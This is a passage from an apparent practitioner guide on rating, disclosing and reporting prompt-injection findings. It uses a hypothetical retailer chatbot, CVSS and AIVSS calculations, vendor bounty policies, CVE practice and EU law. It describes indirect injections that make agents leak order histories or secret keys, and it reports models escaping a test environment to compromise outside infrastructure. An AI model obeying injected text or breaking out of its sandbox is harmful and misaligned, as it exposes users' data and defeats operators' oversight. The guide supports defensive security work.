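CVSS base scores also leave out much of what makes an injection serious. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes them as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity", which the organisation using the software should adjust for its own circumstances. This works for a flaw in a product that thousands of companies install, but the severity of the retailer's weakness depends largely on which tickets its chatbot can open and whom it can email.

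The retailer can adjust the score with CVSS's threat and environmental metrics. For example, nobody outside the team has the payload and nobody has reported an attack, so the retailer could lower the score by setting exploit maturity to "Unreported". FIRST asks people to label scores by the metrics they used, so a score from base metrics alone is "CVSS-B" and one that also includes threat and environmental metrics is "CVSS-BTE".

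Forbidden content barely registers at all. The swearing by DPD's chatbot would score 0.0, because it involved no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### AIVSS adds the agent's powers

AIVSS starts with a CVSS score and adds to it according to what the AI agent can do. Huang (2026) announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In OWASP's example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool becomes much more dangerous in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

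The calculation uses two equations:

AARS = (10 − CVSS_Base) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

CVSS_Base is the CVSS 4.0 score, and OWASP warns against substituting one from version 3.1. AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount the agent's capabilities add. It can add only part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so a flaw with a low CVSS score can rise the most.

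Factor_Sum is the total of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. For the retailer's chatbot they might be:

| Factor | What earns a full point | The retailer's chatbot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | Sends emails unsupervised | 1.0 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | Reads tickets; emails only the person who opened one | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its tools | Acts on typed requests and ticket text | 1.0 |
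| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | Uses mainly the ticket | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | Obeyed the attachment in some sessions only | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Logs its tool calls but not its reasons | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory between sessions | Remembers only the current session | 0.5 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles or crosses customer accounts | Uses one fixed service account | 0.0 |
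| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | Works alone | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Changes its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code | Cannot change itself | 0.0 |
| **Total** | | | **5.0** |

The threat multiplier (ThM) is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default, 0.97, so close to 1.00 because many injections are plain language that an attacker can copy without adapting code. The retailer's team has a working demonstration, so 0.97 applies.

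The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or ineffective protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection tested under realistic conditions. The retailer had several guardrails, but none stopped this attack, so the factor is 1.00.

The full calculation is:

1. Gap: 10 − 5.3 = 4.7
2. AARS: 4.7 × (5.0 / 10) × 0.97 = 2.2795
3. AIVSS before rounding: (5.3 + 2.2795) × 1.00 = 7.5795
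4. AIVSS to one decimal place: 7.6, which is High

AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, but OWASP cautions that scores from the two systems are not directly comparable. Automatic summaries would affect the three methods differently:

| Method | An employee asks for the summary | The chatbot summarises every ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Important | Critical |
| CVSS | 5.3, Medium | 6.9, Medium |
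| AIVSS | 7.6, High | 8.4, High |

Only Microsoft's rating moves to a new level, because its table makes user interaction the dividing line between Critical and Important.

### Problems with the AIVSS factors

The retailer's chatbot scores 0 on the identity factor because it uses a fixed service account, even though that account can read every customer's orders. The tools factor could capture some of this risk, but only if the analyst knows to count it there.

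An attack that works only occasionally may score lower in CVSS because the attacker can't rely on it, whereas unpredictable behaviour raises the AIVSS score because the operator can't rely on the agent. Both approaches are sensible, but an analyst who chose "Present" under CVSS and then gave full marks for non-determinism under AIVSS would lower and raise the score for the same fact.

The mitigation factor has more influence than any of the ten ratings. If the retailer's managers argued that its guardrails gave partial protection, the score would fall from 7.6 (High) to 6.3 (Medium). A factor of 0.83 limits any finding to 8.3. A factor of 0.67 limits it to 6.7, so a strongly mitigated finding cannot reach High, however much damage it might do.

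Scores remain surprisingly high after a repair. With the access rule in place and the minimum factor of 0.67, the retailer's leak would still score 5.1, although the rule blocked every attempt in the retest. OWASP set this minimum, which it calls provisional, because it believes no protection can account for everything an agent might do. It would be clearer to close the retailer's leak as fixed and separately rate the remaining weakness, that attachments can still direct the chatbot.

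OWASP's prompt injection example also shows how much the result depends on the CVSS score. In it, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives this a CVSS score of 2.1 and a factor sum of 6.5, which raises the score to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the main risk comes from how the company deployed the assistant, and that limiting the assistant's powers would help more than patching the flaw.

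The CVSS score of 2.1 depends on a rating of "Active" for user interaction, which OWASP justifies by saying that the attacker must hold a conversation. FIRST defines user interaction as participation by someone other than the attacker. With that metric set to "None", the CVSS score would be 6.3 and the AIVSS score 8.6. The agent's powers would then add 2.3 points instead of 5.0, which is much weaker support for OWASP's conclusion.

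Spektion, a security company, considers AIVSS hard to adopt and its scores hard to keep current, given how often AI tools change. It also says the method needs a published CVE, but the equations need only a CVSS score, which OWASP calculates for each of its invented scenarios. The complaint about keeping scores current is stronger, because a new tool or a longer memory can change several factors at once.

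### Precise numbers from rough judgements

An AIVSS score such as 7.6 is calculated from ordinal judgements, which put things in order without establishing how far apart they are. AIVSS adds half a point for the step from partial to full autonomy and half a point for the step from no memory to session memory, but nobody has shown that these steps are equal. It also weights all ten factors equally in every calculation, even though OWASP's own matrix lists different factors as important for different risks.

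CVSS has a similar problem. Its experts ranked groups of flaws, and FIRST then spread that ranking over the scores available in each severity band. The retailer's score falls from 5.3 to 2.3 when one metric changes, but that does not mean the danger has more than halved. CVSS also omits things a manager would want to know, such as the number of customers affected and the likely financial loss. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

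OWASP acknowledges that the gap between severity scores of 5.0 and 6.0 does not represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9.0 and 10.0, and it tells people not to average scores across findings. If a retailer reported that its average severity had fallen from 7.1 to 6.4, the figure would have no clear meaning. OWASP also advises treating scores within one band as equivalent, so findings scored 9.4 and 9.7 should have the same priority.

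That advice makes the boundaries between bands very important. OWASP treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High, but treats 7.0 and 8.9 as equivalent. A half-point disagreement about one factor can move a borderline finding into another band. The warning against averaging is also awkward for the method itself, which adds ten ordinal ratings to produce a score.

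One alternative is to leave out the decimal score. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, has turned the CVSS 4.0 groups into a decision table that converts an analyst's choices directly into a rating such as Medium or High. The AIVSS team is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which uses decision trees to help each organisation choose what to do about a flaw. Both methods still depend on judgement.

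If a customer or a tracking system requires a score, the red team should give the inputs as well. The retailer's severity entry could then read:

| Method | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI classification | Important | Another user's data; an employee must ask for a summary |
| CVSS-B 4.0 | Medium (5.3) | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:L/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N |
| AIVSS v0.8 | High (7.6) | CVSS 5.3; factor sum 5.0; threat multiplier 0.97; mitigation factor 1.00 |
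| Main uncertainty | Low to High under CVSS | Whether six successes in 20 count as reliable, and how much data an attacker could collect |

The team's provisional "High" is still defensible because any member of the public can open another ticket and try again. But an engineer can now see that the rating depends on what the chatbot can do as well as on the missing check, and a manager who prefers "Medium" has to identify the entry they think is wrong.

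## Who is told, and what enters the public record?

The retailer's finding now has a severity rating, but only the retailer's staff know about it. Other companies may use the same ticket software or the same model, and they will stay exposed until somebody tells them.

The finding starts in the retailer's internal tracker, where one named person should be responsible for it. That person has to work out who controls each faulty part.

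| Who hears about it | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's engineers | Immediately | Switch off the email tool, then add the access rule |
| The maker of the ticket software | If the missing check is in its product, not the retailer's settings | Add the check for every customer |
| The model's supplier | If the attack shows something new about the model | Retrain the model or improve its filters |
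| The public | After a fix or an agreed delay | Update the ticket software, or check their own chatbots |

The supplier almost certainly knows that its model sometimes obeys text in attachments, so reporting one more example may change nothing. A report is more useful if the attack works far more often than the supplier's published tests suggest. The red team used test accounts, so no customers were harmed. If the logs showed that a real outsider had used the same attack, the retailer would also have to consider the affected customers and any legal duty to report the incident.

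### Coordinated disclosure and shared models

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This works best when one company controls the affected product and can patch it. Users then learn about the problem when they can do something about it. If the vendor stops answering, the finder has to choose the publication date alone, as Rehberger did with Devin.

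A weakness in a model is harder to disclose because hundreds of products may use that model. Its supplier can make an attack less likely to work but probably can't rule it out, so people may never all agree that the problem is fixed. Product makers can limit what the model can access, but they will finish at different times. Publishing after the first maker finishes exposes the products that aren't fixed yet, and warning every maker in advance makes a leak more likely.

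The retailer's team could get round this by splitting the disclosure. It could agree with the maker of the ticket software on a date to disclose the missing check, which has a definite fix, and separately describe the model's behaviour in general terms, without the attachment's text.

Reporting a weakness to every affected company may achieve little. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an earlier case in which researchers reported a text-encoding weakness to the makers of several commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the makers did not introduce fixes at the time.

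More recently, the researcher Aonan Guan found similar weaknesses in three programming agents, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. The agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs on a software project, and read text that outsiders could write, such as the titles of proposed changes. Guan used an indirect injection to make each agent reveal secret keys.

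The three companies handled the reports differently:

- **Anthropic** received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. When Guan confirmed that it could, the company raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and added to the security advice in its documentation.
- **GitHub**, which Microsoft owns, first called the finding a "known issue" that it could not reproduce. It paid $500 the following March.
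- **Google** paid an amount that it did not disclose.

None of them published an advisory (a public notice of a flaw and its fix) or assigned a CVE identifier. Guan worried that people still running older versions might never learn they were exposed.

### What vendors agree to hear about

Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies from lists of AI products by the market-analysis firm Gartner. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, on its website and through search engines. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying, and the rest offered only an email address or similar contact.

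Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers counted how often those policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

These are small numbers. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, but that percentage comes from 14 mentions among 264 companies.

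Vendors most readily accept flaws defined by what an attacker gains, and they often reject those defined by the kind of attack or by bad output. The retailer's team should therefore open its report to the software maker with the leaked order history. If the report opens with "prompt injection in attachments" instead, the vendor may mistake the same finding for something it has already decided not to fix.

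Some vendors excluded AI flaws, saying that the model was behaving as expected or that the finder had not shown a measurable effect on security. Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Reporting a success rate and the number of attempts won't satisfy a rule like that, but it gives the vendor a claim it can check.

About two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the other policies. Policies that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to commit to a response time (65%, compared with 31% of the others). Among 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

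The sample leaves out companies like the retailer, which add a chatbot to a website but don't sell AI products. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look at such companies suggests that their policies do not yet cover AI flaws. Because the retailer's chatbot handles its customer service, a stranger who found the leak might have no person to report it to.

### The large developers' rules

In 2025 the large model developers disagreed about whether a bounty suits this kind of flaw. OpenAI argued that it does not, because problems with a model's security are not separate vulnerabilities "that can be fixed directly". Google rejected jailbreak reports on the grounds that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It ran a separate programme for reports of abuse. Anthropic sought reports about its models' safety and had extended its bounty to the safeguards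 around them.

These positions differ less than they seem to. OpenAI and Google were mainly describing model weaknesses, which a patch can't remove. An injection that takes another customer's data also involves a product with too much access, which someone can fix.

Microsoft made this distinction explicit in its AI bounty rules of late 2024. It offered $4,000 to $30,000 for flaws that it rated Critical or Important and normally paid nothing for an injection that affected only the attacker, as under its current Copilot programme. The 2024 rules also excluded problems that Microsoft could address by changing only its documentation and patterns for which it was already investigating a broad fix, though a report of either could easily describe a real injection. If Guan's report to Anthropic had gone to Microsoft under those rules, the documentation change could have counted against a payment.

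Vendors also change the rules often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, and Microsoft made the most. A finding that a vendor rejected last year may be in scope now, so a red team should read the vendor's page on the day it reports and keep a copy.

Companies sometimes deal with AI flaws that their main programmes don't cover. Eight of the companies in the study excluded AI problems from their main programme but offered another channel for reporting them, usually without a reward. Others fixed AI flaws although their policies had never mentioned AI. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, published an advisory about an injection that could run an attacker's code, although its disclosure policy had no rules on AI.

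### When a finding gets a CVE identifier

The maker of a flawed product often assigns the CVE identifier itself, as Microsoft did for the Copilot flaws that Rehberger and Varonis reported.

An injection finding is a good candidate for a CVE if it depends on a specific fault that the product's maker can correct. The retailer's finding fits this description if the ticket software fails to check who may read a record and other companies use that software. If the retailer's own engineers wrote the software and nobody else uses it, a CVE would have little purpose, because no outsider has anything to update.

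Some findings don't fit the CVE system. A model's general tendency to obey instructions in attachments isn't a fault in one product, and the CVE Program generally advises against assigning CVE numbers to filter bypasses. When DPD's chatbot swore, it didn't break a security boundary, so there was no vulnerability to number.

Guan's findings were different because they exposed real keys through identifiable products. The Next Web attributes the silence to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents, since these flaws come partly from the model's behaviour and the available fixes are incomplete. That explains some hesitation but doesn't excuse it, because companies can evidently use the CVE system for agents when they choose to. Microsoft has assigned CVE numbers to injection flaws in Copilot, and the same article mentions three CVEs in a tool Anthropic makes for connecting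 agents to code repositories.

IBM points out that most patch-management tools and compliance frameworks rely on CVE identifiers, so a flaw without one may never appear on a security team's dashboard. The consequences are worst for software that customers install and update themselves, like the agents in Guan's research. When a chatbot runs entirely on the vendor's servers, the vendor can fix it for everyone at once, though customers may still want to know whether anyone used the flaw before the fix.

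Ordinary flaws often lack a CVE too, so a missing CVE is weak evidence that a vendor treats prompt injection as a special case. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software, most of which have nothing to do with prompt injection. By 2 November the company had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some had both. Fewer than one in twenty had a CVE. That share may rise as the projects work through their backlog, but Anthropic notes that some maintainers fixed a flaw without publishing anything.

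OWASP's quarterly round-ups of attacks on AI systems include cases with and without CVEs. OWASP (2025) draws on online sources and direct reports, and includes researchers' demonstrations as well as attacks that did damage. OWASP describes the 2026 edition for January to April as not exhaustive, and the one for the second quarter as six selected cases. The third-quarter edition gives CVE references "where available".

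The round-ups are useful for learning how attacks happened, but not for estimating what share of injections receive a CVE. With only six cases, that share could change by about 17 percentage points if the editors had chosen one case differently.

### What an ATLAS case study records instead

A case study in MITRE ATLAS identifies the target of an attack and who carried it out, then lists their steps in order, with a tactic and a technique for each. It also distinguishes incidents, in which someone attacked a real target, from exercises by researchers.

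An attack can enter the public record even if the vendor doesn't agree that its product was at fault. Slack first told PromptArmor that its search had worked as intended, which would weaken a request for a CVE. The attack still has an ATLAS record, AML.CS0035, because the sequence of events is useful even when people disagree about the cause.

For the retailer, the record would begin with the outsider preparing a document and attaching it to a ticket. It would then list the indirect injection (AML.T0051.001), the chatbot's request for a second customer's ticket, and the email that sent out the order history. Another company could compare those steps with its own chatbot, even if it used a different model and ticket software.

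But a case study can't serve as a patch notice, because it describes a sequence of events, while security scanners look for product names and affected versions. If the retailer's finding involved a flaw in commercial ticket software, it would ideally have both a case study and a patch notice.

### Why OWASP's incident data nearly dropped prompt injection

For the 2026 edition of its list of LLM risks, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with a record of past failures for the first time. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classification showed that 6,639 had enough detail to sort by type of risk, while the other 1,075, about 14%, did not.

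OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. Its leaders did not want one unusual year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who work on these systems.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data.

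The weights don't fully explain how prompt injection kept first place. Invicti describes Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second, as the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agreed. If it came second in both and OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, its result would have been 2.0. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would have done worse:

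0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If OWASP combined scores instead of ranks, a large lead in the vote could have made up for a low incident count. Either way, prompt injection's first place depends on what practitioners believe, so a red team shouldn't cite it as evidence that injections cause the most recorded harm.

### Do the defences work, or do the findings go unrecorded?

OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it argues that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates the danger because companies are already working to prevent attacks.

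Some evidence supports this. Recent models resist injection much better than older ones in their developers' tests, and companies have added limits on what a chatbot can do. When an attack fails, there is no vulnerability to record in a database.

But Steve Wilson, a co-founder of the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. If he is right, permissions and other limits outside the model, rather than better models, would have to be the main reason for the low incident count. The incident data can't confirm this because it doesn't include the attacks those limits stopped.

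Alternatively, many successful injections may never enter the record. This happened to Guan's three findings, which the companies confirmed and paid for without creating the CVE records or advisories that a vulnerability database would collect. It is likely to happen elsewhere too, because more than a third of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, and some of the others excluded injections. Neither Guan's findings nor these policies show how many injections go unrecorded.

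The labels may also hide some injections. If a public record describes a chatbot's leak of customer data but omits how someone caused it, a classifier would probably file it under Sensitive Information Disclosure. The retailer's case could be filed there too if the public notice mentioned only the leaked order history.

The data sources probably overstate misinformation for the same reason that they understate prompt injection. Piao and colleagues examined 1,130 cases in the AI Incident Database, which depends heavily on press reports and public submissions. They warn that the database may over-represent misinformation, which people notice and journalists cover, and miss technical flaws that companies fix quietly. If the harm database that OWASP used has a similar bias, some of the gap between the two risks comes from who writes the reports.

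Under-recording has better direct evidence than the defence effect, because Guan's cases are known examples of findings that disappeared from view. The two explanations can both be true, though, and OWASP's wording is consistent with both. An exploit may be missing from a public database because someone blocked it or because nobody published it. Other companies' protections are worth copying for the retailer if defences explain the low count, but if missing records explain it, those protections may be failing without anyone announcing it.

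### What counts of bounty reports can show

Bounty platforms hold some of the missing information. HackerOne, which runs programmes for many companies, receives reports that never become public, including the one Guan sent to Anthropic. A rise in prompt-injection reports on such a platform is evidence that more people are finding and reporting the weakness, but it doesn't show that chatbots have become easier to attack.

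One reason is that more companies now ask for these reports. In 2024 alone, Piao and colleagues found thirteen vendors that explicitly added AI flaws to the scope of their programmes. If ten programmes receive five injection reports each in one year, and 40 programmes receive five each the next, the total rises by 300%, from 50 to 200, even though the number per programme stays the same.

HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd have added OWASP's LLM risks to the labels researchers can choose when they submit a report. A finding that researchers would once have filed as a data leak can now count as prompt injection. They pick the label before anyone at the company has checked the finding.

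Automated tools can produce far more possible findings than people can review, so a count of reported findings may depend on how many reviewers a company has. Anthropic's ledger has this limit. The company's models have found more flaws than it has disclosed, because people have to check each one first.

Counting valid reports per participating programme would remove the effect of new programmes, but not the effects of extra effort or new labels. Tracking how many of those reports led to a CVE or a public advisory would be more informative. If most did, OWASP's incident count would be fairly complete and its explanation would look stronger. But if most ended like Guan's, with a payment and no notice, the low count would mainly reflect what companies choose to publish.

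## What does a compliance team need from a finding?

The retailer can usually choose whether to tell a software maker or a model supplier about its finding, but the law may require it to tell a data protection authority. The compliance team, which checks that the company follows the law and its own rules, determines whether it must.

A compliance team needs to know which obligation or control the weakness affects, who owns the risk, what evidence exists, and whether the company must notify anyone. A control is any measure a company relies on to limit a risk, such as the retailer's access rule. Engineers use the technical write-up to learn which check was missing and how to add it. It contains most of the evidence the compliance team needs, but it has no field for a risk owner or a legal deadline.

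The engineer who adds the access rule owns the repair, but the manager who can decide whether the chatbot keeps running with the remaining danger owns the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for developers of general-purpose models that separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't bind a retailer, but a retailer could use the same division. The board could oversee the risk, the head of customer service own it, the security team monitor it, and internal auditors check the others' work. Under the code, the people with these responsibilities should also get staff, money and information. The risk's owner needs to be able to pay for a fix and delay a launch.

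### Guidance, certifiable standards and law

The frameworks that compliance teams cite differ in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Document | Status | What it asks of testing and records |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | Voluntary guidance | Evaluate the system's security and resilience, and document the results |
| NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Voluntary guidance | Red-team generative AI, including for prompt injection |
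| CSA AI Controls Matrix (2025) | Voluntary list of controls | Establish who is responsible for each control and how they meet it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Certifiable standard | Assess AI risks, test systems, correct failures and keep records |
| EU AI Act, GDPR, Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Depends on the company's role and the system's use |

A contract can make any of the voluntary documents binding. If the retailer promises a business customer that it follows the NIST framework, the customer may ask to see the records.

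The NIST framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and roles, Map covers the system's context and risks, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. The retailer's finding belongs mainly under Measure 2.7, which covers security and resilience. AI 600-1 adds suggested actions for generative AI under the same headings, including red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection under Measure 2.7. It also recommends analyzing red-team results further before basing policy on them. The working group that advised on AI 600-1 concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, according to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*.

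Neither NIST document sets a pass mark. A properly recorded result of six leaks in 20 attempts would satisfy Measure 2.7 about as well as a result of none in 20. The leaks matter under Manage, where the retailer has to decide how to respond to them.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines a company uses to run its AI. An outside body can audit the company against the standard and issue a certificate. The company must assess its AI risks, choose how to treat them, and explain which of the standard's listed controls it applies. Those controls include testing AI systems, keeping event logs and communicating incidents, but the standard doesn't prescribe red teaming.

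When something fails, the company has to deal with it, look for the cause, correct it, check that the correction worked and keep a record. The retailer's finding already includes a cause, a fix and a retest, so it needs little rewriting for this purpose. The certificate covers the management system, not the chatbot, so a certified company can still run a chatbot that leaks. An auditor would mainly want to see that the company noticed the leak and acted.

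The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more specific. It has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and divides responsibility among the companies in the supply chain, such as the model provider and the application provider. This helps the retailer because it didn't build the model. Controlling access to customer records is the application provider's responsibility, so the retailer can't pass it to its model supplier.

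### What the EU AI Act requires of testing

Duties under the AI Act depend on a company's role and its system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A retailer that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand could be both.

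The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Answering questions about parcels isn't on the list, so these rules probably don't apply to the retailer's chatbot. They would apply to the model in David C's example, which scores CVs for a recruiter and follows an instruction hidden in one of them.

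The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It lists attacks on AI, including inputs designed to cause a mistake, but doesn't mention prompt injection. The hidden instruction in the CV fits the general wording well, because an outsider alters the score. A direct injection is a harder case, because the person typing it may be authorised to use the system, and a lawyer could dispute whether they count as an unauthorised third party.

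Article 15 also gives no maximum attack success rate. Protection has to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in those for general-purpose models. Until there are agreed standards, no number proves compliance, so a provider can only show what it tested, what it found and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

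Article 55 covers a much smaller group, the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice are the most capable models. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model itself. The testing must look for systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public security. A developer could meet that duty without testing whether its model leaks a shop's order histories, and the Act keeps the documents the developer gives to the authorities confidential. The retailer therefore can't treat its supplier's compliance as evidence about its own chatbot.

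### Which duties apply now?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. On 5 December 2026 the position is:

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55: adversarial testing and incident reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, so it applies now |
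| Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity, Annex III uses such as recruitment | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed |
| Article 15: the same, for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028, postponed |
| Article 73: serious-incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The amended *Article 113* delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not delay Article 73 (the last row). But the delayed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see who would have to file a report under Article 73.

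If a provider put a system on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act will generally apply to it only after a significant change in design. Chatbot operators often replace the underlying model, so it could matter a great deal whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. The warning is fair for a retailer, mainly because the law most likely to apply to its leak is the GDPR, which the Omnibus on AI didn't postpone.

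### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. In some cases the period starts when the deployer learns of the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first.

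Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading any unlawful leak from a high-risk system might be reportable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reads the definition more narrowly and would make an infringement reportable only if it significantly interfered with people's rights on a large scale. One leaked order history would not meet that test, even from a high-risk system. The filter is meant to spare authorities many reports that need no action. But the words "large scale" don't appear in the legal definition, and the Commission put the draft out for consultation until 7 November 2025, so a provider should check for a later version before relying on it.

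The draft also limits reporting to harm from a system's intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. After years of published cases, a provider would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an instruction hidden in a CV, especially if its own red team had documented the attack.

The draft also says that a deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. The provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and edited logs among such alterations. Engineers usually want to patch first, so they need to save the logs and settings before they do. Saving them first is good practice at the retailer too, even though Article 73 doesn't cover its chatbot.

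Most reports go to national market surveillance authorities. Under the European Union's amendments, however, the provider reports to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group of companies developed both the model and the system, with some exceptions. The AI Office also handles systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

Incident reporting is already happening for systemic-risk models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred,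 where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to a news report relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A compliance officer at the retailer would ask much the same about a leak.

### When leaked personal data triggers notification

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the retailer if it sells to people in the EU. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, regular tests of whether the protections work. A red-team exercise is one way to test a chatbot that reads customer records.

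A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If a real outsider had received another customer's order history, that would be a personal data breach. Under Article 33, the retailer would have to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the retailer to tell the customer as well. The retailer must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

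The risk of a leak depends on what the chatbot exposed and who received it. An order for a garden hose may be harmless with no name attached, but it could be dangerous if it includes a home address and the recipient is a former partner the customer is hiding from. A severity score such as 5.3 doesn't capture this, so the finding should list the types of data exposed.

The red team's test used invented customers, so it involved no personal data and no breach. But the live chatbot had the same flaw, so the finding should prompt a search of the live logs for any case where the chatbot opened one customer's record while working on another's ticket. Data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A test showing that a leak is possible doesn't provide that certainty, but a matching log entry probably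 would.

The notification must describe the breach, give the approximate number of people and records affected where possible, and explain the likely consequences and the response. The retailer can send this information in stages. The tool log would supply most of the figures, which is another reason to save it before anyone changes the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting notification to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so a company that uses a standard form should check it against the text in force.

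If the flaw is in commercial ticket software, the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* may also apply. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. An authorised red-team test isn't active exploitation. But if the retailer found that an outsider had used the flaw and told the software's maker, that could start the maker's 24-hour deadline. The Act covers products with digital elements, and software sold purely as a hosted service often falls outside it.

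### What a crosswalk is for

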